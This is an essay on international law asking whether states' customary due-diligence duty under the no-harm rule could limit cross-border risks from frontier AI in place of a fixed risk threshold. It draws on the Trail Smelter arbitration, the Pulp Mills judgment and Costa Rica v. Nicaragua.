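# Due diligence under the no-harm rule as an alternative to a fixed AI risk level

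## The question and the legal terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, most of the leading ones in the United States and China, but the possible harm extends beyond those countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) counts AI harms as cross-border when their effects or causes reach beyond one state's territory, and includes potentially catastrophic ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the important risks as falling on all of humanity, including people in states that develop no frontier AI. So someone in Peru may bear part of the risk of a training run in California and have no say over the rules for it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was referring to this imbalance in February 2026 when he said that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries"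 (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*).

The no-harm rule is an old rule of international law that grew out of disputes over problems such as factory smoke and river pollution. It requires a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. The level of care the state must show is called due diligence. The question is whether this duty already requires states to limit the risks that AI poses to foreigners, even though governments have never agreed how much risk is tolerable.

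### A fixed risk level

The more obvious remedy is a fixed risk level, an internationally agreed figure for the highest tolerable probability of a stated harm from AI, such as a yearly chance of mass deaths. Other dangerous industries have such figures, though national regulators set many of them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the US aviation regulator wants the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

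Writing in Time in late 2024, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a numerical limit on AI risk as part of a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, would decide what counts as too close. Developers could still build general-purpose models if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of a model was less than "say, 0.002% per year".

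That is one chance in 50,000 per model per year. A limit like this would replace an argument about danger with a pass-or-fail test. The lab would submit its estimate, and the regulator would let the model go ahead only if the estimate was within the limit. The limit would be the same in California and in Beijing, and foreigners could at least in principle check whether a state was enforcing it. It would not cap the total risk, though. If twenty models were each exactly at Barten's limit and their risks were independent, the chance of humans losing control of at least one of them would be about one in 2,500 each year.

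Barten's figure is an illustration, and its basis is doubtful. He describes it as the threshold that people accept for nuclear reactors, but *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post announcing his follow-up paper, cites a US goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor core, which is five times looser. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, suggested in legal testimony in December 2025 that humanity would accept an extinction risk of around one in 100 million per year, according to the passage reproduced in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. That is 2,000 times lower than Barten's number. The gap somewhat overstates their disagreement because they were discussing different harms, and humans could lose control of an AI without going extinct. Still, both men worry about much the same danger. Russell also said that putting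 any percentage on the risk is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

Governments have come no closer to setting a fixed risk level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recounts that at the 2024 Seoul summit they declared an intention to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without mitigation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the thresholds offered since then are mostly qualitative or based on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likewise finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require them to add protections if a model can perform some dangerous task. An outsider can learn from such a threshold what the developer will do when a model reaches it, but not how likely a disaster is at that point.

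The companies' own documents have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no developer that expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI, for instance, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no acceptable probability for it. Most treaty proposals also avoid risk figures. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that most would regulate models above some amount of training computation, with suggested thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Computation is much easier to measure than danger but is only a rough proxy for it.

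Britain has the closest thing to an official plan for agreed limits. *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, covers Prime Minister Andy Burnham's announcement on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek a "Manchester" accord during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It describes the aim as internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk. The plan contains no number and does not yet bind any other state.

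### Four objections from sovereignty

A sovereignty objection is an argument that a risk limit set from outside wrongly takes a decision that belongs to each state. Four of them bear on a fixed risk level:

- The consent objection: a state has to obey only the limits it has accepted, so a number that other states agree among themselves does not bind it.
- The domestic-choice objection: how much danger to accept for how much benefit is a political decision, and each country should make it through its own institutions.
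- The difference objection: states differ in wealth, in exposure to the risk and in what they stand to gain, and a single number ignores all of this.
- The outside-judge objection: someone would have to decide whether a state had complied, and that would hand foreigners power over its laws and companies.

The US government makes the domestic-choice objection most bluntly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and that other governments should do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also reports that he rejected a "global regulator". The objection has a serious basis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a risk estimate usually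 counts only harms, and that benefits are considered when somebody chooses what level is acceptable. Governments could therefore agree completely on the probabilities and still have to choose a limit.

Sovereignty is a concern for China as well as the United States. Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, describes a paper that Beijing submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026. China has nonetheless been more open to international oversight than the United States has. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose such oversight within the UN framework.

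Several sources support the difference objection. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, observes that governments' views of the risks diverge sharply, especially between developed and developing countries. Kratsios argued in Delhi that focusing on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries" from the AI economy (Mint, *US totally rejects global AI governance*). Even at an international meeting on AI safety in November 2026, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

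Finke argues that a treaty could fail before anyone signs it if it would let a council of experts estimate the probability of catastrophe and decide on that basis when restrictions should end. A government might disagree with the council because it worries more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or because it is less cautious. Finke expects states to see that possibility as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join. He also notes that states have accepted intrusive checks before when they were frightened enough, as when the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let international inspectors in.

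### A duty that already exists

The no-harm rule applies between a state of origin, where the risky activity takes place, and an affected state, which suffers or may suffer the harm. The state of origin owes the affected state a level of care that rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm. States don't first have to agree on a risk percentage at a treaty conference. A court would still have to decide how much care was enough in a given case, so it is an open question how many of the four objections the rule avoids.

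The no-harm rule is binding under customary international law, which does not require a treaty. A practice becomes customary law only when states generally follow it and accept it as law. The practice consists of what states do and say officially, and it must be widespread and reasonably consistent, though not unanimous. Acceptance as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, means that states follow the practice because they believe the law requires it. Governments nearly everywhere roll out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, but this is not customary law because none of them believes it is legally required.

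A customary rule binds states that said nothing while it was forming, and it binds new states too. It does not bind a persistent objector, a state that openly opposed the rule while it was forming and kept doing so. Norway is the usual example. In 1951 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, held that a supposed ten-mile limit for measuring the mouths of bays would in any event not apply to Norway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to its coast. A state that begins to object only after the rule has formed is still bound.

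A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that consent to it, and those states can often leave. In the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined, the termination provisions mainly deal with a state that wants to withdraw before the treaty has achieved its purpose. He recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty. Customary law has no withdrawal clause. When President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, he ruled out a new treaty or regulator but did not release the United States from its existing customary duty.

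A government in that position would do better to reply that the duty never covered AI. It could argue that states accepted the no-harm rule for smoke and rivers, where harm physically crosses a border, and that nobody has shown the same general practice and acceptance for software. If that is right, the government does not need to have been a persistent objector. Much of the legal argument depends on whether the no-harm rule is instead a general principle about dangerous activities. If it is, AI is just a new case of it, and a claimant does not need to find a separate custom about AI.

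### What an advisory opinion is worth

Customary law is not enacted in a single text, so lawyers rely heavily on courts to say what it contains. When the ICJ decides a dispute between two states, its judgment binds those two states. The court can also give an advisory opinion, a statement of the law requested by an international body such as the UN General Assembly. Advisory proceedings have no opposing parties, and the opinion does not in itself bind any state.

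An advisory opinion still carries considerable authority. *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), an analysis from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the court's unanimous climate opinion of July 2025 as an authoritative interpretation of law that the court cannot force any country to follow. The legal principles that the opinion clarifies do bind states. A government does not break the law merely by ignoring an advisory opinion, but it does if it violates an existing duty that the court has described correctly. Chatham House gives the example of the United States, which may still owe the customary duties in the climate opinion despite having left the Paris Agreement.

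An opinion on climate change is only indirectly useful for AI. It can show what the general duty requires, but further argument is needed to show that the duty extends to training a language model.

### Effort and outcome

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, meaning a duty to make the required effort, rather than an obligation of result, which is a duty to reach a stated outcome. A driving instructor, for example, has an obligation of conduct to turn up, teach properly and correct dangerous habits. If she does so and her pupil fails the test through nerves, the instructor is not in breach. But if she had guaranteed a pass, she would have had an obligation of result, and the failure would put her in breach however well she had taught.

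Harm to an affected state does not by itself prove that the state of origin broke the no-harm rule, because harm can occur even when that state had sensible laws and enforced them. A state that made no effort cannot defend its conduct by pointing out that nothing has happened yet, but lawyers disagree about whether a court could find a completed breach at that stage. This is a large gap for frontier AI, because a finding that comes only after a catastrophe is of little use.

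A fixed risk level would be closer to an obligation of result, because a state's diligent efforts would not be enough if the risk stayed above that level. But the required result is a probability, and a foreign inspector who can measure sulphur in the air has no instrument to measure a one-in-50,000 chance of losing control of a model.

### Why a state answers for a private company

Private companies build most frontier AI, and a state is not automatically responsible for what they do. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of ministers, regulators and soldiers are attributable to the state. So are a company's acts if it exercises governmental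 authority, if it acts under the state's direction or control, or if the state later adopts the acts as its own. A company's acts are not attributable to a state merely because the company holds a licence or pays taxes there.

But a state's failure to act is its own conduct. If a legislature never passes a safety law, or a regulator knows about a dangerous practice and does nothing, that omission by an organ of the state meets the first condition even if the company's conduct is not attributed to the state.

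The ICJ reasoned this way about the US embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in November 1979. In its 1980 judgment, the court held Iran responsible because the authorities knew they had to protect the embassy, had the means to do so and did nothing. The court did not treat the initial attack itself as an act of the Iranian state, but the occupation became one when Iran's leaders later endorsed it and decided to continue it.

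Chatham House similarly reads the climate opinion as placing no direct obligations on businesses and affirming that states must regulate them. In an AI case, a claimant would therefore not have to show that a government ordered or even wanted a training run. The complaint would be that the government knew or should have known of the danger, could have done something about it, and did not take reasonable care.

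The second condition is harder to meet in the AI case than in the Iranian one. A treaty expressly required Iran to protect foreign embassies, but no treaty yet states a comparable duty toward foreigners whom a frontier model endangers. A claimant therefore has to find that duty in the no-harm rule.

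## The Trail Smelter arbitration

Lawyers usually trace the no-harm rule to a dispute over smoke from Trail, a town in British Columbia about seven miles from the US border. The Canadian Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company smelted lead and zinc there, which gave off sulphur dioxide. In 1925 and 1927 the company put up two stacks 409 feet high and greatly increased its output. The arbitrators' award, in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941), puts sulphur emissions at about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 and nearly 10,000 in 1930. The gas travelled down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees.

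J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its smoke was causing damage, and paid a number of farmers. The payments ended around 1928, when local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the US government had raised the matter with Canada, and the two governments asked the International Joint Commission, which handles questions along their border, to investigate. In 1931 the commission valued the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. It allowed nothing for lost taxes or trade, according to a summary published by the United Nations. The two governments did not both accept the report, and in 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing.

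### The 1935 agreement and the sums paid

In April 1935 the two countries signed a treaty in Ottawa to end the dispute. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932, and a tribunal of an American member, a Canadian member and a Belgian chairman would decide the rest. The tribunal had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington since then and what Canada owed for it, whether the smelter should have to stop causing damage, what operating measures it should adopt, and whether those last two decisions called for any further compensation. It had to apply US law on such matters as well as international law, and both governments promised to carry out its decisions.

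The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, less than 4 per cent of the claim. Of this, $16,000 was for timberland and the rest was for farmland and other land. The arbitrators found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock or property in the town of Northport. They also rejected a claim for losses to local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because those losses were too indirect and remote. For the same reason, a tribunal might well reject a state's claim that foreign AI had damaged its economy.

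The United States had also asked for compensation for a violation of its sovereignty, measured by what it had spent investigating the smoke. The tribunal held that the treaty did not cover such costs. It left open whether Canada had violated US sovereignty.

The final decision, in March 1941, awarded no further damages. The United States had claimed another $34,807 for the three years to October 1940, but the tribunal found that it had not proved any damage in that period. By then the company was capturing most of its sulphur, and in 1940 it released about 127 tons a day, compared with 300 to 350 tons in 1930. Canada paid a total of $428,000, plus a little interest on the 1938 award. According to EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution*, the United States returned $8,828.19 in unused compensation in 1950.

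### The principle and its two conditions

The 1941 decision is famous for its ruling on the smelter's future operation. Before restricting the smelter, the tribunal had to decide what Canada legally owed the United States. It held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory, or to people or property there. The word "permit" covers a government that lets a private company do the damage. Canada therefore had to ensure that the smelter's conduct met Canada's own international obligation.

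The principle applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The arbitrators took both conditions from Supreme Court cases between US states, in which the Court had been reluctant to intervene.

The condition of serious consequence requires a claimant to show harm grave enough to justify telling another state what to do. The tribunal never set a figure for this. The bar seems not to have been very high, since the tribunal found $78,000 in damage over nearly six years, or about $13,600 a year, though the much larger damage before 1932 presumably counted too. The usual threshold today is significant harm, which need not be serious, so a modern claimant should find it somewhat easier to meet.

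The claimant's own behaviour can weaken its case. When Missouri sued Illinois over sewage in the rivers, the Supreme Court refused to intervene, in part because Missouri was discharging sewage into them too. A country would have similar trouble complaining about a rival's training runs if its own frontier AI companies took the same risks, but a country with no such companies, such as Peru, would not.

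Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than in an ordinary civil suit, where a claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. For this standard, the tribunal relied on a case in which New York tried to stop a New Jersey sewage scheme. New York lost after some experts predicted offensive smells and deposits in New York Bay and equally reliable ones predicted that the water would be clean enough. Under this standard, a claimant loses when good experts are evenly split about a future harm, and experts are badly split about whether humans will lose control of AI.

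At Trail the United States had to prove that there was damage and that the smelter had caused it. Nobody disputed that the trees were in poor condition. The US experts mostly blamed sulphur dioxide, while the Canadian experts blamed insects, disease, drought, fires and bad logging. The tribunal thought all the experts were honest but suspected both sides of overstating their case.

The tribunal also used data from automatic recorders that the two governments had installed to measure the gas in the air. The recorders often registered gas at almost the same moment in places many miles apart. Surface winds, which witnesses for both sides believed carried the smoke down the valley, could not explain this. The tribunal concluded that the gas travelled in a higher air current and came down when that air mixed with the air below.

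The tribunal required less precise proof of the amount of damage. Once a claimant had proved the injury and its cause, an approximate figure based on reasonable inference was enough. But the claim for 1937 to 1940 still failed under the strict standard for cause. The tribunal reviewed the fumigations that the United States complained of and found no proof that any of them had injured a crop or a tree.

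The arbitrators also discussed a Swiss case about danger rather than damage. The canton of Soleure had sued its neighbour Argovia over a shooting range that endangered Soleure's territory. The Swiss federal court first banned the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Argovia had made planned improvements, although some risk would remain. The court thought that demanding the removal of all danger went too far, and held that a canton did not have to take more precautions near a border than in its interior. The arbitrators used the case only to illustrate that the duty is relative. Applied to AI, the Swiss test would require a state to take the same care with foreigners as with its own people, so it would do little to protect foreigners from a state that is reckless with everyone.

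The tribunal ordered the smelter to refrain from causing any fume damage in Washington for which a US court would award compensation in a private lawsuit. If such damage occurred even though the smelter had followed all the operating rules, compensation was still due, and the two governments were to arrange the payment. This is closer to an obligation of result than to an obligation of conduct, and the tribunal did not decide the case by asking whether Canada had shown due diligence. Later courts made the no-harm rule a duty of care.

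### Hourly limits on sulphur

The treaty also required the tribunal to say how the smelter should operate. In 1938 the arbitrators thought they knew too little to set permanent rules, so they ordered a trial period lasting until October 1940. They put the trial under Reginald Dean and Robert Swain, the scientists the two governments had appointed to assist the tribunal. The scientists' team studied the air over the valley with balloons and aircraft while the smelter ran under several experimental sets of limits.

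They found that mornings were the worst time in the growing season. During the calm early hours, gas from the stacks could collect in a layer high above the valley floor. When the rising sun warmed the ground, the layer broke up and the gas came down along the whole valley at once, usually at about nine or ten o'clock. Recorders gave little or no warning. The only protection was to release less gas in the hours before the layer broke up.

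The permanent regime therefore limited emissions hour by hour. The limit depended on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence, meaning the gustiness of the air, because gusty air usually disperses gas faster. A wind was favourable if it had blown at five miles an hour or more for half an hour in a direction unlikely to carry gas over the border. The United Nations edition gives these limits for the growing season, April to September, in tons of sulphur per hour:

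| Time of day | Bad turbulence, unfavourable wind | Bad turbulence, favourable wind | Fair turbulence, unfavourable wind | Fair turbulence, favourable wind | Good turbulence, unfavourable wind | Good turbulence, favourable wind | Excellent turbulence, any wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midnight to 3 a.m. | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 a.m. to 3 hours after sunrise | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
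| 3 hours after sunrise to 3 hours before sunset | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 hours before sunset to sunset | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Sunset to midnight | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

From October to March the limits were the same, except that the smelter could release two tons more per hour when the wind was favourable and the turbulence was bad or fair.

The smelter also had to adjust its emissions to the recorders' readings. One recorder stood at Columbia Gardens, between the smelter and the border, and sent its readings automatically to the smelter's smoke control office. If it showed at least 0.3 parts of sulphur dioxide per million for two twenty-minute periods in a row on a summer day with an unfavourable wind, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them if turbulence was bad. The restriction lasted until the reading had stayed at 0.2 or below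 for an hour. In rain or snow, the smelter had to cut emissions by two tons an hour. The company had to keep a second recorder near Northport and, at least until the end of 1942, a third near the border at Waneta. It also had to send both governments a monthly summary of its sulphur output.

The regime required the smelter to emit less than the limits allowed whenever prudent operation of the plant called for it. Even with a separate limit for each part of the day, the tribunal kept a general duty of care for situations the limits did not cover.

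The numerical limits also needed some interpretation. Within weeks Dean and Swain noticed that the zero in the table, read literally, would often shut down the whole smelter, because a little gas always leaked from parts of it other than the roasting plants. They wrote to the chairman that they had meant the limits only for the roasting plants, and the arbitrators confirmed this.

The arbitrators expected the science to improve and included a procedure for changing the regime. From the end of 1942, either government could ask for it to be amended or suspended. If the other refused, each would appoint a scientist, and the two would decide. If the two could not agree within three months, they would choose a third scientist as chairman. If they could not agree on a chairman, the president of the American Chemical Society would choose one. The scientists' decision was final, and they could loosen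 the limits as well as tighten them. They and the governments' investigators had a right to inspect the smelter.

The first no-harm case therefore ended with numerical limits on the tons of gas the smelter could emit. The company could calculate its emissions from its own records, and the arbitrators derived the limits from the gas concentrations that damaged vegetation. They rejected a US proposal for a fixed payment whenever the concentration in the air passed a certain level for a certain time, because they thought it would hamper the smelter unnecessarily. A regulator setting a fixed risk level for AI would have no comparable measurements to work from.

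Canada and the United States had also each chosen an arbitrator and promised in advance to obey the tribunal's decision, so neither could complain that outsiders had imposed a limit on it.

### How far the case is a precedent

In the 1935 treaty, signed before the hearings began, Canada accepted international responsibility for the damage. According to the United Nations text, it also did not question the general principle that a state must protect other states from injurious acts by people within its jurisdiction. The tribunal therefore never heard a government deny this duty. It said that Canada had the duty "apart from the undertakings in the Convention" (the 1935 treaty), but it could probably have ordered everything it did under the treaty alone.

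The arbitrators also had no international decision on air or water pollution to follow. They pointed to older cases about the duty to protect other states, beginning with the Alabama arbitration of 1872, in which Britain had to pay for letting Confederate warships leave its ports. For pollution they relied on US Supreme Court decisions. Their leading example was Georgia's suit against two copper smelters in Tennessee, where the court held that a sovereign could fairly demand that its air not be polluted on a great scale. The court added that Georgia alone could decide whether the demand did its own citizens more harm than good. This reverses the domestic-choice objection, since here the affected state claims the right to decide which dangers its people should bear.

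But Georgia and Tennessee had both joined a federation with a common court, and sovereign states have not. The arbitrators answered that such decisions were a reasonable guide if no international rule contradicted them and nothing in the US Constitution made them unsuitable. They also had specific permission to use US law, and Canada had said it would be "entirely satisfied" with its use. That permission is a good reason to apply US law between Canada and the United States, but a weak reason to bind other states to it.

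The harm at Trail was also unusually easy to deal with. It came from one plant and fell on a stretch of one valley, where experts could inspect the trees. It had already happened, and the treaty let the tribunal restrict the smelter only if it first found that damage had occurred. Both governments had reason to want a moderate rule, because an American plant might one day injure Canadians. A country with no frontier AI developers cannot offer the United States or China that kind of reciprocity.

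The standard reply to these doubts is that later courts adopted the principle. The ICJ has stated the duty in general terms, without restricting it to fumes, including in its 2025 climate opinion. A claimant today can rely on those statements, so it matters much less that Canada conceded in 1935 or that the arbitrators borrowed from American law. Harm is still hard to prove, however. The Trail tribunal had years of recorder data and three growing seasons of supervised trials, and still found much of the damage impossible to measure.

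## The Pulp Mills judgment and the duties to assess and notify

In a dispute over two paper-pulp mills, the ICJ explained what a duty of care involves. The River Uruguay forms a border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 2002 a Spanish company, ENCE, applied to build a mill on the Uruguayan bank near the town of Fray Bentos. A Finnish company, Botnia, later chose a site for a second mill a few kilometres downstream. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) ranks Botnia's mill among the largest in the world. Argentina feared for the river and for tourism on its own bank, and sued in May 2006. ENCE abandoned its site that September, but Botnia's mill started up in November 2007 while the case was still pending.

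In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties to inform, notify and negotiate. It also held, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not broken its substantive duties to protect the river from pollution.

### The river treaty and its commission

Argentina could sue only because it and Uruguay had signed a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, which lets either country take disputes about the Statute to the ICJ. The court could rule only on such disputes, so it refused to consider Argentina's complaints about noise, bad smells and the sight of the mill. No treaty gives the court similar power over AI, so a state that wanted to sue over a training run would first have to show that the defendant had accepted the court's jurisdiction in some other way.

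The Statute also set up a joint river commission, which takes its decisions by agreement between the two countries. A country that plans works liable to affect the river has to follow these steps:

1. It informs the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country.
2. If the commission thinks it might, or cannot decide, the country sends the plan and the technical data to the other country through the commission.
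3. The other country has 180 days to respond. If it raises no objection, the work can go ahead.
4. If it objects, it gives its reasons and suggests changes, and the two countries have another 180 days to agree.
5. If they fail, either can go to the ICJ.

Uruguay skipped most of these steps. The commission asked for ENCE's environmental assessment in October 2002 and again in April 2003. Uruguay sent a summary written for the public, and in October 2003 it authorised the mill without answering two further requests. It authorised Botnia's mill in February 2005 without sending the commission anything about it. Argentina began to receive the Botnia file six months later.

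Uruguay replied that the companies had themselves told the commission about the mills. The court held that this could not replace notice from the government, because the duty to inform belonged to the state. By the same reasoning, a developer's published safety report on a new model would not fulfil any duty its government had to notify other states.

In 2005 the two governments set up a technical group to negotiate, which met twelve times without reaching an agreement. While it was meeting, Uruguay let Botnia build a chimney and concrete foundations, and it later argued that the foundations were only preparatory work. The court held that Uruguay should not have authorised any construction until the talks were over, because negotiating would be pointless if one side was already building the mill.

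After the talks failed in February 2006, Uruguay was free to proceed at its own risk. Argentina had argued that construction must wait for the court's ruling, and Uruguay had objected that this would let one country block a project essential to the other's development. The court sided with Uruguay and added that the Statute did not make the judges responsible for approving or refusing the mill. Argentina was therefore entitled to information, a chance to object and a delay of up to about a year, but Uruguay kept the final decision.

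The only remedy the court gave for Uruguay's procedural breaches was a declaration that its conduct was wrongful, which the court held was sufficient satisfaction. It refused to order Uruguay to dismantle Botnia's mill, because Uruguay had broken only procedural duties. The judgment came five years after Uruguay authorised the mill. A government that believes it is in an AI race could easily decide that the benefits of going ahead outweigh the harm of a declaration like this.

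### What due diligence requires

Paragraph 101 is one of the four paragraphs of the judgment that matter most for other disputes. In it, the International Court of Justice described prevention as a customary rule that originates in the due diligence a state owes in its own territory. A state must "use all the means at its disposal" to keep activities there from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The court did not require Uruguay to refuse the mill, although a literal reading would have, since refusal was one of the means at its disposal. The phrase suggests that a rich state with expert regulators has to do more than a poor one. The paragraph refers only to environmental damage, which is narrower than the harms people fear from AI.

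Paragraph 197 deals with the Statute's duty to prevent pollution. The court held that this was a duty to act with due diligence, not an obligation of result as Argentina had argued. A state has to adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and monitor both public and private operators. A state that passed an excellent AI law but never inspected a laboratory would not meet this standard. The court was interpreting a treaty between two countries, but other judges have applied the passage outside that treaty. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea quoted it to explain the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies.

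In paragraph 204, the court held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects on the environment, wherever a proposed industrial activity might have a significant harmful impact across a border, particularly on a shared resource. Its reason was that states had widely accepted the practice. A state that plans such works without an assessment has not exercised due diligence. The court did not survey what states actually do before announcing this rule. Uruguay did not oppose it and agreed that it had to carry out an assessment, just as Canada had conceded the principle at Trail.

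In paragraph 205 the court let each state decide what an assessment should contain, provided that the state considered the project's size, nature and likely impact, and took due care in the assessment itself. Argentina wanted Uruguay to meet the standards of a European convention on cross-border assessments and of guidelines from the UN Environment Programme, but neither country had joined the convention. The guidelines were not binding, and they required only a level of detail that matched the project's likely environmental significance. The assessment has to come before the project, and where necessary the state has to monitor the effects for as long as the project lasts.

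This freedom made Argentina's criticisms hard to sustain. Argentina complained that nobody had properly considered other sites, but the court found that Botnia had evaluated four locations. Argentina also complained that Uruguay had not consulted the people affected. The court found no legal duty to consult them in any of the instruments Argentina cited, and added that Uruguay had consulted them anyway. People from both countries had submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns at a public hearing in Fray Bentos.

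For AI, paragraph 205 partly answers the domestic-choice objection, since no foreign body writes the test. It also allows a weak test. A government could require developers to assess whether a model helps hackers without requiring them to assess whether humans might lose control of it. An affected state would then have to persuade a court that the omission was itself careless.

### How the court judged the water

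Argentina argued that the Statute took a precautionary approach, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in acting against a threat of serious or irreversible harm, and that Uruguay therefore had to prove the mill harmless. The court accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the Statute, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove the facts it alleged, although the court expected Uruguay to share evidence that could help resolve the case.

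The court also had to decide what counted as pollution. It used the Statute, the river commission's standards and the two countries' own regulations. The commission had mainly set standards for the river's water quality and left each country to regulate most of what its factories discharged.

Dissolved oxygen was a simple case because the commission had set a minimum for river water of 5.6 milligrams per litre. Argentina claimed at the hearings that the average had fallen to 3.8 after the mill opened. The court agreed that this would break the commission's standard if true, but found the claim unproven. Argentina had taken the figure from a Uruguayan report that apparently measured the water's demand for oxygen instead, for which a lower value is better. Another Uruguayan report gave an average of 9.4 for dissolved oxygen itself. Argentina's own scientists had called conditions normal for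 the river, and readings upstream and downstream of the mill were much the same.

Phosphorus was harder. It feeds algae, and both countries agreed that the river already had too much of it. The commission had set no limit for total phosphorus, and neither had Argentina. The court therefore turned to Uruguay's own decree, which had two limits:

- Factory wastewater could contain up to 5 milligrams per litre. The mill's averaged 0.59 in 2008, far below the limit.
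- River water for uses such as drinking and bathing could contain up to 0.025 milligrams per litre. The river exceeded this.

The court still found no breach. The river had been high in phosphorus before the mill opened, and the mill added about 15 tonnes a year to a total of some 19,000, less than 0.1 per cent. Uruguay was also offsetting the addition. Its environmental agency had made this a condition of accepting the extra discharge, and Botnia had made an agreement with the state water company about treating the town's sewage. Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009, but the court was not satisfied that the mill had caused it.

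A single high reading also did not show a lack of diligence. In January 2008 the mill's wastewater contained 13 milligrams per litre of a group of chlorine compounds, more than twice the permitted 6. But the permit allowed the mill to meet the limit as a yearly average, and Argentina had not shown that the problem lasted. The court concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence or that the discharges had harmed the river.

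Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, largely because they thought the court had handled the science badly and should have obtained its own expert advice. The majority shared some of this concern. Several scientists had addressed the court as members of the two legal teams, and the majority said they should have testified as experts so that the other side could question them. A court would need independent advice even more in a case about whether a model might escape human control.

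In each of these disputes the court could compare a measurement with a limit. Both countries had agreed to the oxygen limit through the commission, and Uruguay had set the phosphorus limits itself. If a court took the same approach to AI today, it would find no international limit and might have to rely on the law of the state whose conduct was in question. The Statute gave some protection against lax national rules by requiring both countries to adopt appropriate ones and forbidding them to weaken existing requirements. Customary law has no such clause, so an affected state would have to argue from due diligence alone that the other state's rules were too weak.

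### The road beside the San Juan River

The court returned to the duty to assess in December 2015, in two joined cases usually known as Costa Rica v. Nicaragua. In one of them, Nicaragua sued over a road that Costa Rica had started building in late 2010. The road was about 160 kilometres long, and much of it ran beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Nicaragua complained that soil from the works was washing into the river and that Costa Rica had never assessed the danger.

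Costa Rica argued that an emergency excused it from doing an assessment, because the two countries were in a tense dispute over territory near the river's mouth. The court found no emergency that justified building without one, and noted that Costa Rica had declared an emergency only after work began. It did not decide whether a real emergency could ever be an excuse. A government that skipped an assessment of its AI projects because a rival was catching up would probably raise the same defence.

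The court also divided the duty into steps. Before starting an activity, a state must check for a risk of significant cross-border harm. If there is one, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the affected state where that is needed to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm. Costa Rica failed at the second step. Its road was large, ran close to the river and crossed difficult terrain, but Costa Rica produced its studies only after construction had started. In the other case, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the river without a full assessment. Nicaragua did not need one, because its preliminary study had found no risk of significant harm.

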